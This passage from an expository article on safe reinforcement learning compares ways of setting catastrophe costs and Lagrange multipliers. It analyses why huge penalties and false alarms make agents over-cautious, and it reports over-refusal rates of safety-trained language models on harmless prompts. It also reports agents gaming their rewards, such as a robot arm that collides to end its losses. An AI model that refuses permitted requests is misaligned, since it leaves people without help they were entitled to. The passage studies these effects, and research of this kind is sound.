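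Dividing by 1 + λ also works poorly when M is huge, because it keeps the weight on cost below 1 but doesn't limit the cost itself. With λ = 0.002 and M = 1,000,000, the divisor is 1.002, so a catastrophe still subtracts about 1,996 from the objective.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues treat λ as the output of a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts the heating in a room. The ordinary dual update is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. Such controllers tend to overshoot, because the accumulated error stays high for a while after the current error has gone. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The three terms together make a PID controller.

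After each batch, the method compares the measured cost C with the budget and with the previous measurement:

- The running total I becomes max(0, I + C − d).
- The new multiplier is λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, C − C_previous)).

The designer chooses the three strengths K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method. The derivative term acts only when cost is rising, so it can slow an agent that is approaching the limit without holding back one that is becoming safer.

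Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym on robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The ordinary Lagrangian method overshot or oscillated in most environments. Raising K_I reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the returns, apparently because λ swung between extremes. Adding proportional control gave fewer violations at similar returns and worked over a much wider range of K_I. In the example they show, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

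Stooke and colleagues set cost limits between 25 and 200 per episode, and their costs came from frequent contact with hazards rather than rare catastrophes. When a catastrophe occurs, the proportional term adds 990K_P to λ, and this increase disappears in the next quiet batch. This avoids 99 rounds of excessive caution, but the method uses the same batch to update λ and then the policy. The spike in λ therefore multiplies the gradient from the catastrophe itself, which was already the largest in the training run. They smooth the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noise, which spreads the spike over several batches. With a zero budget, the running total I still never falls.

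They also correct for badly scaled signals. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct λ rises tenfold, and every setting of the controller must rise with it. To avoid retuning, they rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before weighting the two. Training in one Safety Gym task then looked almost the same when rewards were scaled up or down by a factor of ten.

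For a rare catastrophe, this rescaling cancels M. It shrinks the catastrophe's gradient to the length of the reward gradient whether M is a thousand or a million, much as gradient clipping would. In a batch without a catastrophe, the cost gradient consists mostly of the cost critic's estimation errors, and the rescaling enlarges those errors to the same length.

### A cap on the multiplier

A simpler safeguard is to stop λ at some maximum, λ_max. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for a cap high enough that any reduction in cost takes priority over any gain in reward:

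λ_max > R_max / ((1 − γ) × γ^T × H × P_min)

Here R_max is the highest reward per step and T is the length of an episode. H is the smallest difference between any two cost values, and P_min is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a particular state in the sampled episodes. The formula divides a gain by a risk, like the penalty thresholds in the section on finite costs.

Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99, T = 500 and P_min = 0.00001. If the only costs are 0 and M, then H = M. At M = 1,000,000, the cap λ_max is about 1,500, and the effective penalty at the cap is about 1.5 billion. That penalty is the same for every M, because λ_max falls as M rises. But if the signal also contains ordinary costs that differ by as little as 0.1, H is 0.1 and the cap rises to about 15 billion. A catastrophe could then subtract 15 quadrillion from the objective, so the cap no longer keeps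 the gradients under control.

At a zero budget, a lower cap can work well. Once λ reaches the cap and stays there, the agent faces a fixed penalty of λ_max × M, and any fixed penalty above the exact threshold rules out the catastrophe. In the two-policy example, a cap of 0.01 at M = 1,000,000 gives a penalty of 10,000, five times what is needed. If the cap were below 0.002, λ would stop too early and the agent would always go fast. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large a penalty is enough, although the dual update was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

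*Iterative Reachability Estimation* also addresses the cause of the growth. It trains a network to predict the probability p of a future violation from each state. The agent mainly minimises cost where p is high, and maximises reward under a zero-cost constraint where p is low. The method weights the increase in λ from each state by 1 − p, so states where a violation is unavoidable don't drive λ up. In tests on simulated robots and drones, this gave a better balance of reward and safety than several constrained methods. However, the weighting barely slows the growth of λ when the unavoidable risk is small. If even the safest policy has a catastrophe probability of 0.000001, the weight is still 0.999999.

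The predictor must also learn at the right speed. When the researchers slowed its learning too much, the agent became overly conservative. They suggest that λ may grow very large before the predictor converges, making it too difficult to improve reward.

### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian, with a strength ρ. For the expected-cost constraint, the policy gradient then uses the multiplier

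max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d))

instead of λ. The agent faces a higher price as soon as it exceeds the budget, without waiting for λ to catch up. The proportional term in a PID controller has a similar effect, and Stooke and colleagues show that both damp oscillations.

The quadratic term also breaks the tie that made the two-policy example difficult. At M = 10,000 and d = 1, the correct multiplier is 0.2, and with an ordinary Lagrangian every mixture of the two policies is equally good. Suppose ρ = 0.1. If the agent goes fast in 20 per cent of its episodes, its expected cost is 2 and the penalty per unit of cost rises to 0.3, so the penalty for going fast exceeds the reward. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is 0.5 and the penalty per unit falls to 0.15, so the reward exceeds the penalty. Only the correct share of 10 per cent is stable. A quadratic penalty on its own would need infinite strength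 to enforce the limit exactly, but here λ supplies the main penalty, so ρ can stay moderate.

This works if the agent knows C(π), but if it has to use the measured cost, the quadratic term also penalises noise. In the batch example, a policy that meets the budget exactly has a true excess of zero, but its average squared measured excess is 10,000, almost all from the one batch in a hundred that contains a catastrophe. The agent can lower that average only by taking less risk than the constraint permits.

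#### CSPO

*CSPO* adds a quadratic correction whose strength depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy. If the policy is over budget, the shortest step back to the limit has a length equal to the excess divided by the length of the cost gradient. With an excess of 2 and a gradient of length 4, for example, the step is 0.5. Since this would be too aggressive with noisy estimates, the method aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess. The resulting multiplier is

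λ + α × max(0, C(π) − d) / (‖∇C‖² + ε)

where ‖∇C‖ is the length of the cost gradient and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A steep gradient leads to a cautious correction, and a flat one to a stronger push. Within the budget the correction vanishes, so it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

On simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, the method returned to safety faster and kept more of its reward than the Lagrangian and penalty methods it was compared with. It is also useful for large costs because scaling the costs and the budget together doesn't change the length of its correction step. If the designer multiplies them all by a thousand, the excess and the gradient both grow a thousandfold, so the step stays the same length.

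But λ still follows the ordinary dual update, so one catastrophe in the batch example would raise it by 990η. The correction would also act on that catastrophe, reducing an excess that exists only in the measurement. The theory also requires a strictly feasible policy and an upper limit λ_max on λ. When λ_max is large, the training time in the convergence bound grows with its seventh power, so doubling λ_max could multiply that time by 128.

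### A separate multiplier for each state

A single λ gives the cost the same weight in every state. If the agent must be safe from every state, that weight may be too high where there is little danger and too low next to a hazard. Some researchers therefore train a second neural network, a multiplier network, to output a value of λ for each state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this tends to make the instability worse. Raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. As the agent learns to avoid a hazard, it collects less data there, and the network may lose what it learned about the danger. They also say that PID control adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary update.

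Their method, ALaM, first calculates what the multiplier in each state should be:

target λ(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

F(x) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state x. The network then learns to reproduce these targets. The usual approach adjusts the network's parameters directly in the direction of the violation, which can change the multipliers by very different amounts from the update in the theory. ALaM raises ρ in steps of 1 per cent while violations remain large, and caps it at 5 to prevent exploding gradients. It updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps to give the policy time to adapt.

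Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of each. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. A version with a multiplier network and the ordinary update oscillated strongly, while versions with PID control or a single augmented multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. Replacing ALaM's prediction step with the usual parameter update increased the oscillations. The learned multipliers rose around obstacles as a robot moved faster, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

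Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge if the network can represent them exactly, return is a concave function of the policy, and safety is a convex one. They also assume that a finite optimal multiplier exists, which these conditions don't guarantee when the limit is zero. The car that earns an extra 2√p meets the conditions, but no finite penalty is enough. The update would keep raising λ forever, though more and more slowly.

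In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the limit to 0.1 instead of zero to avoid overly cautious policies. This leaves some slack wherever a safe policy exists. But if each unsafe step counts as 1, a limit of 0.1 allows a 10 per cent chance of an immediate one-off catastrophe.

### The epigraph form

So and Fan remove the multiplier altogether. They describe the task with a cost to minimise, such as the time or fuel a robot needs, and safety with a function h that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. They then introduce a target z for the task cost and split the problem in two:

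1. For a given z, find the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers, the highest value of h along the route and the task cost minus z.
2. Find the smallest z for which that minimum is zero or less.

Optimisers call this the epigraph form, and it has the same solution as the original constrained problem.

Suppose a robot has a safe route with a task cost of 10, where h never exceeds −1, and a shortcut with a task cost of 8, where h reaches 1. For each route, take the larger of two numbers, the maximum of h and the task cost minus the target z. At z = 8.5, the larger number is 1.5 for the safe route and 1 for the shortcut. The minimum is above 0, so no route meets both the safety limit and the target. At z = 10, the larger number is 0 for the safe route and still 1 for the shortcut, so 10 is the smallest target that works and the robot takes the safe route. The answer would be the same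 if h on the shortcut reached a million instead of 1.

The target z is subtracted from the task cost and never multiplies a gradient, so a large z can't make the updates grow out of control. It is also in the same units as the task cost, so a sensible range is much easier to choose for z than for λ. During an episode, the agent subtracts the cost of each step from z and continues with the remainder, so a single network can learn to act under many different targets.

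So and Fan trained such policies with a modified PPO, on tasks ranging from toy problems to a simulated F16 fighter jet flying close to the ground. The policies were at least as safe as those from existing methods and could reach and hold their goal from a region of starting states about ten times as large.

Zhang, So and colleagues extended the method to teams of robots. The robots train together, and then each finds its own smallest safe z from local information. On eight simulated tasks, the method was as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed as well as the most aggressive ones, with the same settings throughout. On real drones, it completed two joint tasks with no safety failures, while controllers that planned ahead with a model got stuck or behaved unsafely.

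Both papers assume that the current state and actions determine the next state. In a random world, the highest value of h differs from run to run. If a falling rock has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the robot on any route, no policy can guarantee that h stays at or below zero. A designer could limit the average of this highest value instead, but this brings back the original problem. If the highest value is −1 in normal runs and 1,000 when the rock hits, the average is about −0.999, which satisfies the limit.

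## Why very large costs produce over-cautious policies

An agent trained with a huge catastrophe cost may do less and less of its task, or stop altogether. Inaction can be the best policy under the costs the designer chose. But the agent may also have stopped before it learned to act safely, or it may be avoiding false alarms from a faulty detector. These causes have different remedies, so a designer who sees an idle agent needs to know which one is responsible.

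### When every useful action carries some risk

The two-policy example included a policy with no risk at all, so a penalty far above 2,000 did no harm. Many real tasks offer no such policy. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three options:

| Option | Reward per episode | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.000001 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.001 |

Going slowly beats going fast once the effective penalty λM exceeds 2/0.000999, or about 2,000. It beats stopping only while λM is below 8/0.0000009, or about 8.9 million. Above that, the robot stops, giving up 8 units of reward per episode to avoid a risk of less than one in a million.

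The guarantee that a larger penalty never makes the optimal policy worse therefore doesn't apply here, because it requires a policy that never fails. The range of acceptable penalties is wide, but training can push the penalty outside it. In the earlier example with a zero budget and constant exploration, λM reached 100 million after 10,000 rounds, and at that penalty this robot would stop.

An expected-cost constraint with a budget of 1 leads to the same place as M grows.

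| Catastrophe cost M | Best permitted policy | Expected return | Effective penalty λM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | always fast | 10 | 0 to 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 99% slow, 1% fast | 8.02 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | always slow | 8 | 2,000 to 8.9 million |
| 2,000,000 | 44% slow, 56% stop | 3.56 | 8.9 million |
| 5,000,000 | 11% slow, 89% stop | 0.89 | 8.9 million |
| 10,000,000 | always stop | 0 | 8.9 million or more |
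| above 10,000,000 | none | none | grows without limit |

Raising the catastrophe cost M up to 1,000,000 greatly reduces risk while sacrificing little reward. Doubling M from there cuts the robot's return by more than half and prevents one catastrophe in every two million episodes. When M is above 10 million, even a stopped robot exceeds the cost budget.

### Return and cost as the multiplier varies

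*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of trade-off on eight simulated tasks. In four of them, a small robot circles, drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task, the researchers trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times per multiplier.

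Return and cost both fell as λ rose, except over small ranges in two tasks where return rose slightly. The amount of return the agent lost for each unit of cost it cut varied widely. In the circling task, the agent could cut its cost to about 20 per episode and lose little return, but cutting it further lost much more. In the button task, the agent lost roughly the same amount of return for each unit of cost throughout.

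Tightening the cost limit can leave the return almost unchanged or remove most of it. With the ordinary dual update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 left the return in the circling task at about 42, but cut it from 22.8 to 6.6 in the goal task and from 5.6 to 0.5 in the button task. A designer could not have predicted these differences from the limits alone.

Spoor and colleagues also compared automatic updates with the best fixed multiplier for each limit, which they read off the measured curves. They tested two limits per task, for a total of 16 cases. Among methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, the ordinary dual update earned the highest return in seven cases, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, all three methods exceeded the limit.

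The fixed multiplier was often too cautious. In all four running tasks with a limit of 25, its average cost was between 0.5 and 6.3, so most of the budget went unused. For the ant, its average return was −2,602, compared with over 3,300 for both automatic methods. The ant's returns varied enormously, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the gap.

Variation between runs is itself a reason for caution. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs break it, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. In the button task, a stricter limit would substantially reduce performance.

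These costs were frequent and moderate, so the study provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. It also used the gradient rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced, which largely cancels the effect of the cost's size.

Other researchers have varied a penalty directly:

- In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a backup controller can take over from a simulated cheetah, which pays a penalty each time. Larger penalties made the trained agent safer but lowered its return. With one kind of backup controller, any penalty above zero was enough for the agent to learn to be safe, but with another, based on a rule of thumb, the penalty had to be relatively large.
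- *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) trained simulated pedestrians to walk to their destinations. They did so most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and both larger and smaller penalties made them worse at navigating.
- In *The One RING* (2024), a penalty of just 0.1 cut an indoor robot's collision rate from 7.77 to 4.03 per cent.

A small penalty can affect the average cost when collisions are frequent, as they were for the indoor robot, which collided in more than half of its runs before the penalty was added. The penalty for a rare catastrophe must be much larger to have the same effect.

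### Stopping before learning to act safely

The three-option example assumes that the robot is already skilled at going slowly. Suppose an untrained robot causes a catastrophe in 5 per cent of its attempts, and only practice can reduce this rate to one in a million. With an effective penalty of 10,000, going slowly is the best policy for a skilled robot, but an attempt by the untrained robot is worth 8 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −492, so stopping is better.

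Moving becomes worthwhile once the risk falls below about 0.0008. The robot needs practice to lower its risk that far, but until then training discourages it from practising. With a penalty of a million, the risk would have to fall below about 0.000008 before moving became worthwhile. This is one argument for raising a penalty gradually.

A single early accident can make the robot over-cautious. Suppose the robot keeps a running average of the value of moving and shifts it a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the average is 8, one catastrophe lowers it to −992. The robot then chooses to stop, and while it is stopped it gets no new results from moving that could correct the average.

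The robot would need 46 safe attempts in a row to bring the average back above zero. If exploration makes it move in 1 per cent of its episodes, those attempts take about 4,600 episodes. If each attempt still carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of completing all 46 without another catastrophe is only 9 per cent. A penalty ten times larger raises the number of attempts to 68 and lowers the chance to 3 per cent.

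The experimental evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw slower learning with large penalties in their lava grid, which is consistent with the mechanism. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) warn that a self-driving agent may learn never to move if progress carries the lowest weight in its reward, but they give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result.

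The clearest case of learned waiting involves ordinary costs rather than catastrophic ones. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot got its main reward for being at a target when the episode ended. It also received penalties throughout the episode, which were larger while it walked. Because training discounted later penalties, the robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then sprint, still reaching the target. The researchers corrected this by adding a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

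Training can also collapse into unsafe behavior instead of excessive caution. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot arm to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, agents without an extra reward term for keeping clear of the pillars ended up colliding every time, possibly because the arm lost some reward at every step and a collision stopped the losses. The chain-walk agent went straight to the unsafe state for the same reason when the penalty was too small.

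None of these experiments separates the effect of an early catastrophe from other possible causes of permanent inaction. A designer could test for this effect by starting a second training run, with the same penalty, from a policy that can already do the task. If the second agent keeps working, the first probably stopped because it never learned to act safely. If the second agent also stops, the penalty is probably too high or the detector is at fault.

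### False alarms

So far, we have assumed that the agent incurs the cost M only when a catastrophe really happens. In practice, a sensor, a program or another neural network detects catastrophes, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a catastrophe happens in one episode out of a million and the detector always catches it. The detector also raises a false alarm in one episode out of a thousand. A million episodes then contain about 1,000 false alarms and one real catastrophe, so about 99.9 per cent of the cost charged to the agent comes from false alarms.

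At M = 1,000,000 and a budget of 1, the slow policy exactly meets the constraint if the detector is perfect. With the false alarms, its measured cost is about 1,001. The implied risk cap d/M now applies to all alarms, true or false, so the agent has to reduce them to one in a million. If alarms go off at random even when the robot is stopped, no policy can comply.

Suppose instead that false alarms occur only when the robot moves. The slow option then appears to carry a risk of about 0.001, and stopping becomes the better choice once λM exceeds about 8,000. The threshold for giving up the fast option stays at about 2,000. The robot therefore correctly chooses the slow option only for penalties between about 2,000 and 8,000, compared with 2,000 to 8.9 million before. A designer who picks a huge penalty to be safe will almost certainly exceed this range.

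False alarms also change what the agent learns, because nearly all of the cost signal comes from the detector's mistakes. If shadows set off the alarm, the agent learns to avoid shadows, and the one real catastrophe in a thousand alarms has little influence on the policy.

A designer who knows what fraction of alarms are genuine can assign a smaller cost to each alarm. If one alarm in a thousand is genuine, a cost of M/1,000 per alarm gives the right average. But the fraction depends on what the agent does. Once the agent has learned to avoid the shadows that cause false alarms, most of the remaining alarms may be genuine, and the cost per alarm will then be about a thousand times too small.

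### Language models with a learned cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added an expected-cost constraint. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their judgments were used to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness.

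The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Dai and colleagues first wrote a hard constraint that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and updated the Lagrange multiplier λ during training.

Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. With no margin, nine answers that score −2 offset one that scores 18. The language model can therefore meet the limit partly by making harmless answers even more harmless.

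Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators rated the final model more helpful than the original, so overall the constraint did not make it too cautious to be useful.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. At 5 and above, the model became more harmless but less helpful, and at 0.5 and below the reverse happened. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, which could decrease once the answers were safe enough.

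#### How often the cost model is wrong

In tests by Dai and colleagues, the cost models from the three rounds correctly classified 95.6, 84.5 and 85.9 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe. These figures count false alarms and missed harms together. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) counted them separately on 1,000 answers from the same project's test data. The *Safe RLHF* cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but it also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones (91 per cent).

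The two results are hard to reconcile, since the second implies an overall accuracy of only 58 per cent. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting a competing cost model, which flagged just 22 of the safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. An independent test would be more informative than either result.

The *Safe RLHF* cost model may raise false alarms because of how it is trained. It learns from safety labels and from comparisons between answers. Even when two answers are both harmless, comparing them pushes up the cost of the slightly less harmless one. Five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons, and in a worked example this is enough to give a safe answer a positive cost. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats all ten comparisons as being between the same two answers. In real data, comparisons with more harmful answers would push the cost back down.

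The cost model also seemed to react to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". It scored a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained those words. Such false alarms may teach a language model to avoid certain words, even in warnings, rather than to refuse.

If 91 per cent of safe answers really did trigger an alarm, one possible reason the trained model was still helpful is that the cost is a graded score. A cost model that puts its zero point in the wrong place can still rank answers usefully, and the designer can adjust the margin. This would not work with a detector that assigns a cost of either 0 or M, because every false alarm would receive the same cost as a real catastrophe.

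#### Measured over-refusal

Pandit and colleagues also tested a high fixed penalty multiplier with their own cost model. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to prompts designed to get around the safety training remained unsafe. With a fixed multiplier of 30, every answer scored as safe, but helpfulness dropped substantially, even for answers that were already safe and potentially useful. The comparison changes both the size of the multiplier and whether it adapts, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to size alone.

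Researchers measure over-refusal more directly by counting how often a model turns down harmless requests. A common test is OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous and that widely used models tend to refuse.

| Source | Model or training method | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Safety Alignment* | before safety training | 53% |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment* | the paper's method | 66% |
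| *Efficient Safety Alignment* | a rival method with similar safety | 99% |
| *UpSafe°C* | before safety training | 26% |
| *UpSafe°C* | fine-tuning on example answers | 40% |

The first three results come from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), and the last two, which count only full refusals, come from *UpSafe°C* (2025). *UpSafe°C* also found that the same fine-tuning raised full refusals from 2.9 to 12.2 per cent on a second set of harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found refusal rates above 20 per cent on harmless prompts after safety fine-tuning, and the tendency to refuse such prompts appeared early in training.

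These numbers show that two models with similar safety scores can differ greatly in how many harmless prompts they refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both refusals of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones. A catastrophe count alone would make the model that refuses 99 per cent look as good as the one that refuses 66 per cent. None of the methods behind these numbers uses a learned cost under a constraint, so the numbers don't measure the effect of a large M.

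Successors to *Safe RLHF* have mostly changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the trained model meets the cost limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs, not just the average, with a reference model's. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates an answer. These changes address harmful answers that don't show up in the average cost. They don't correct a cost model that mistakes safe answers for harmful ones, and a stricter limit gives those mistakes more influence.

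### When caution is the right price

A defender of huge costs can reply that some events are bad enough to justify this much caution. In the three-option example, a penalty of 8.9 million equals the reward from about 1.1 million slow episodes. If the designer would give up 1.1 million deliveries to prevent one catastrophe, the robot should stop. Many people would give up that many deliveries to prevent the loss of a town, but few would do so to prevent a broken window.

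This reply is sound when the penalty reflects a considered judgement about the event, the estimated risks are roughly right, and stopping is as safe as it looks. It doesn't justify a penalty that reached 100 million because λ kept rising during training, since nobody chose that number to reflect how bad a catastrophe would be. Nor does it justify the caution of an agent that never learned to move safely or one that stopped because of false alarms. Those agents give up reward without the intended gain in safety.

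#### The risks of doing nothing

Stopping is often less safe than it looks. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash behind it, and a language model that refuses a medical question may leave someone without urgent advice. If the cost signal covers only what the agent actively does, it does not count these harms.

Suppose that when the delivery robot stops, it blocks a road and causes an equally bad accident in one episode out of 100,000, and that the detector doesn't record these accidents. The true risk of stopping is then about 0.00001, ten times the risk of going slowly. Raising M from 1,000,000 to 5,000,000 makes the robot stop in 89 per cent of its episodes. The recorded risk falls to a fifth, while the true risk rises about ninefold.

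The obvious remedy is to penalise inaction too, as the designers of the walking robot did, but this can make a catastrophe the better option. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a self-driving agent that faces a blocked road and does better by hitting the obstacle than by waiting, because the penalties for lack of progress eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. They also avoid penalising timeouts, because a car at a junction sometimes has to wait.

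A huge catastrophe cost would prevent that collision, but it would also make a moderate penalty for waiting ineffective. At λM = 100 million, the three-option robot would choose to move again only if stopping lost it more than 82 units of reward per episode, about ten times what it earns by going slowly.

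## How the size of the cost could be chosen

A designer who gives a catastrophe a huge cost M still has to choose its size. Behaviour depends only on the ratio d/M in a constraint, and only on the size of λM relative to the reward in a penalty. Choosing M therefore means choosing a probability of catastrophe in the first case and an exchange rate between catastrophes and reward in the second.

### From a tolerated probability

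If the designer can name the highest tolerable probability of a catastrophe per episode, δ, the cost follows by division: M = d/δ.

There are published targets of this kind in aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, so each one may cause at most one accident per billion hours.

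For an agent that flies one-hour episodes with a budget of 1, the overall target gives M = 10 million. With ten-minute episodes, M has to be 60 million, because each episode may carry only a sixth of the hourly risk. If the 100 failure conditions each had a cost of a billion and shared one budget, the constraint would cap their combined probability at one in a billion, which is a hundred times stricter than the overall target. A cost of a billion is right only if each condition has its own constraint and its own budget.

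The decision that matters here is δ, and M is just a way of entering it into the training code.

The method works if someone can justify δ and check that the agent meets it, and both are harder for a learned policy than for an aircraft. Confirming a rate of one accident per billion flight hours through test flights alone would take about 3 billion accident-free hours, so aviation engineers also rely on analysis. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes acceptable ways to show that aircraft equipment complies with the FAA's safety rule. It covers how to calculate the average probability of failure per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind it. A neural network has no list of parts with known failure rates to use in such a calculation.

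An aircraft manufacturer can also stay well below the permitted risk, whereas an agent that maximises reward tends to use all of it.

### From a stated indifference

Instead of a probability, the designer can state how many successful trips would make up for one crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates the trade-offs implied by published reward functions. It reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten in detail, usually with help from the original researchers. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten.

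For each reward function, they estimated the total undiscounted reward G of three trips:

- a successful trip to the destination
- a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway
- a "trip" in which the car stays parked.

Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions rank these two outcomes the other way round. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.)

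For the other two, they looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At that rate, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. The distance driven per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

A reward function implies a minimum average distance between crashes. A policy that crashes more often than this scores worse than not driving at all. A longer minimum distance means a stricter reward function.

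The stricter of the two comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The car loses 0.1 every tenth of a second, 0.1 whenever it changes speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) in a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second. The return is −31.4 for a typical successful trip of 40 metres in 29.6 seconds, −120 for staying parked until the two-minute time limit, and about −2,342 for crashing halfway at average speed. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, which omits the speed term, but their final result includes it.) Driving and staying parked have the same expected return at p = 0.96, or one collision per 1.02 km.

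Knox and colleagues compared this with estimates of how far different groups of Americans drive between police-reported collisions. The least safe group was drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, whose figure they estimated by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to drivers of that age. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would count as acceptable even under the LeTS-Drive reward.

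The table gives their estimates for four of the reward functions.

| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

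In the 2018 town-driving task, a collision penalty of 100 is too small to make crashing worse than parking, because the car earns 60 points every tenth of a second at full speed and so recovers the penalty in less than a fifth of a second. In another task, a penalty of 10 is enough.

These estimates depend on many assumptions about trip lengths, speeds and time limits. For example, if parking in the crowd task lasted one minute instead of two, the distance per collision would rise from 1.02 to about 3.2 km. That is still far below the roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers.

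The same equation can be used to choose a penalty. Requiring the LeTS-Drive car to match the drunk teenagers would take a collision penalty of about 4.4 million instead of 2,300, and requiring a million kilometres per collision would take one of about 2.2 billion. People can understand and argue about the judgement behind these penalties, but penalties this large bring back all the training problems.

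#### Raising the penalty gradually

One reason to choose a small collision penalty is that a large one can stop an unskilled agent from ever practising. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward function should reflect what people want, whatever the agent can currently do. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a small collision weight at first and raising it to its real-world value as the agent improves.

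In the delivery robot example, how fast the penalty could rise depends on how fast the risk falls. Each delivery earns 8, so while the robot causes a catastrophe in 5 per cent of its attempts, any penalty above 160 makes stopping the better choice. Once the risk has fallen to 0.1 per cent, the penalty can rise to 8,000. When the risk is near one in a million, it can rise to about 8.9 million. The designer has to estimate the risk to decide how fast to raise the penalty, and estimating it becomes harder as catastrophes become rarer. The early stages also require a simulator, because the robot will cause many catastrophes while the penalty is low.

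Knox and colleagues did not test this proposal. They list it among the directions for further work.

#### Newer driving rewards

Most newer reward functions fail the same test. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the car up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of its route it completes. A collision ends the trip and deducts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns 49 points, more than the zero it would earn by staying parked. The main penalty for crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route. This loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, so a crash after 99 per cent of the route loses only 2 points in total.

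Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, it wouldn't discourage the car from starting to drive. The resulting policy scored 64 out of 100 on a simulated driving benchmark, 42 points more than an earlier method with a more complicated reward. When they trained with the earlier reward on larger batches of data, the car often learned not to drive at all.

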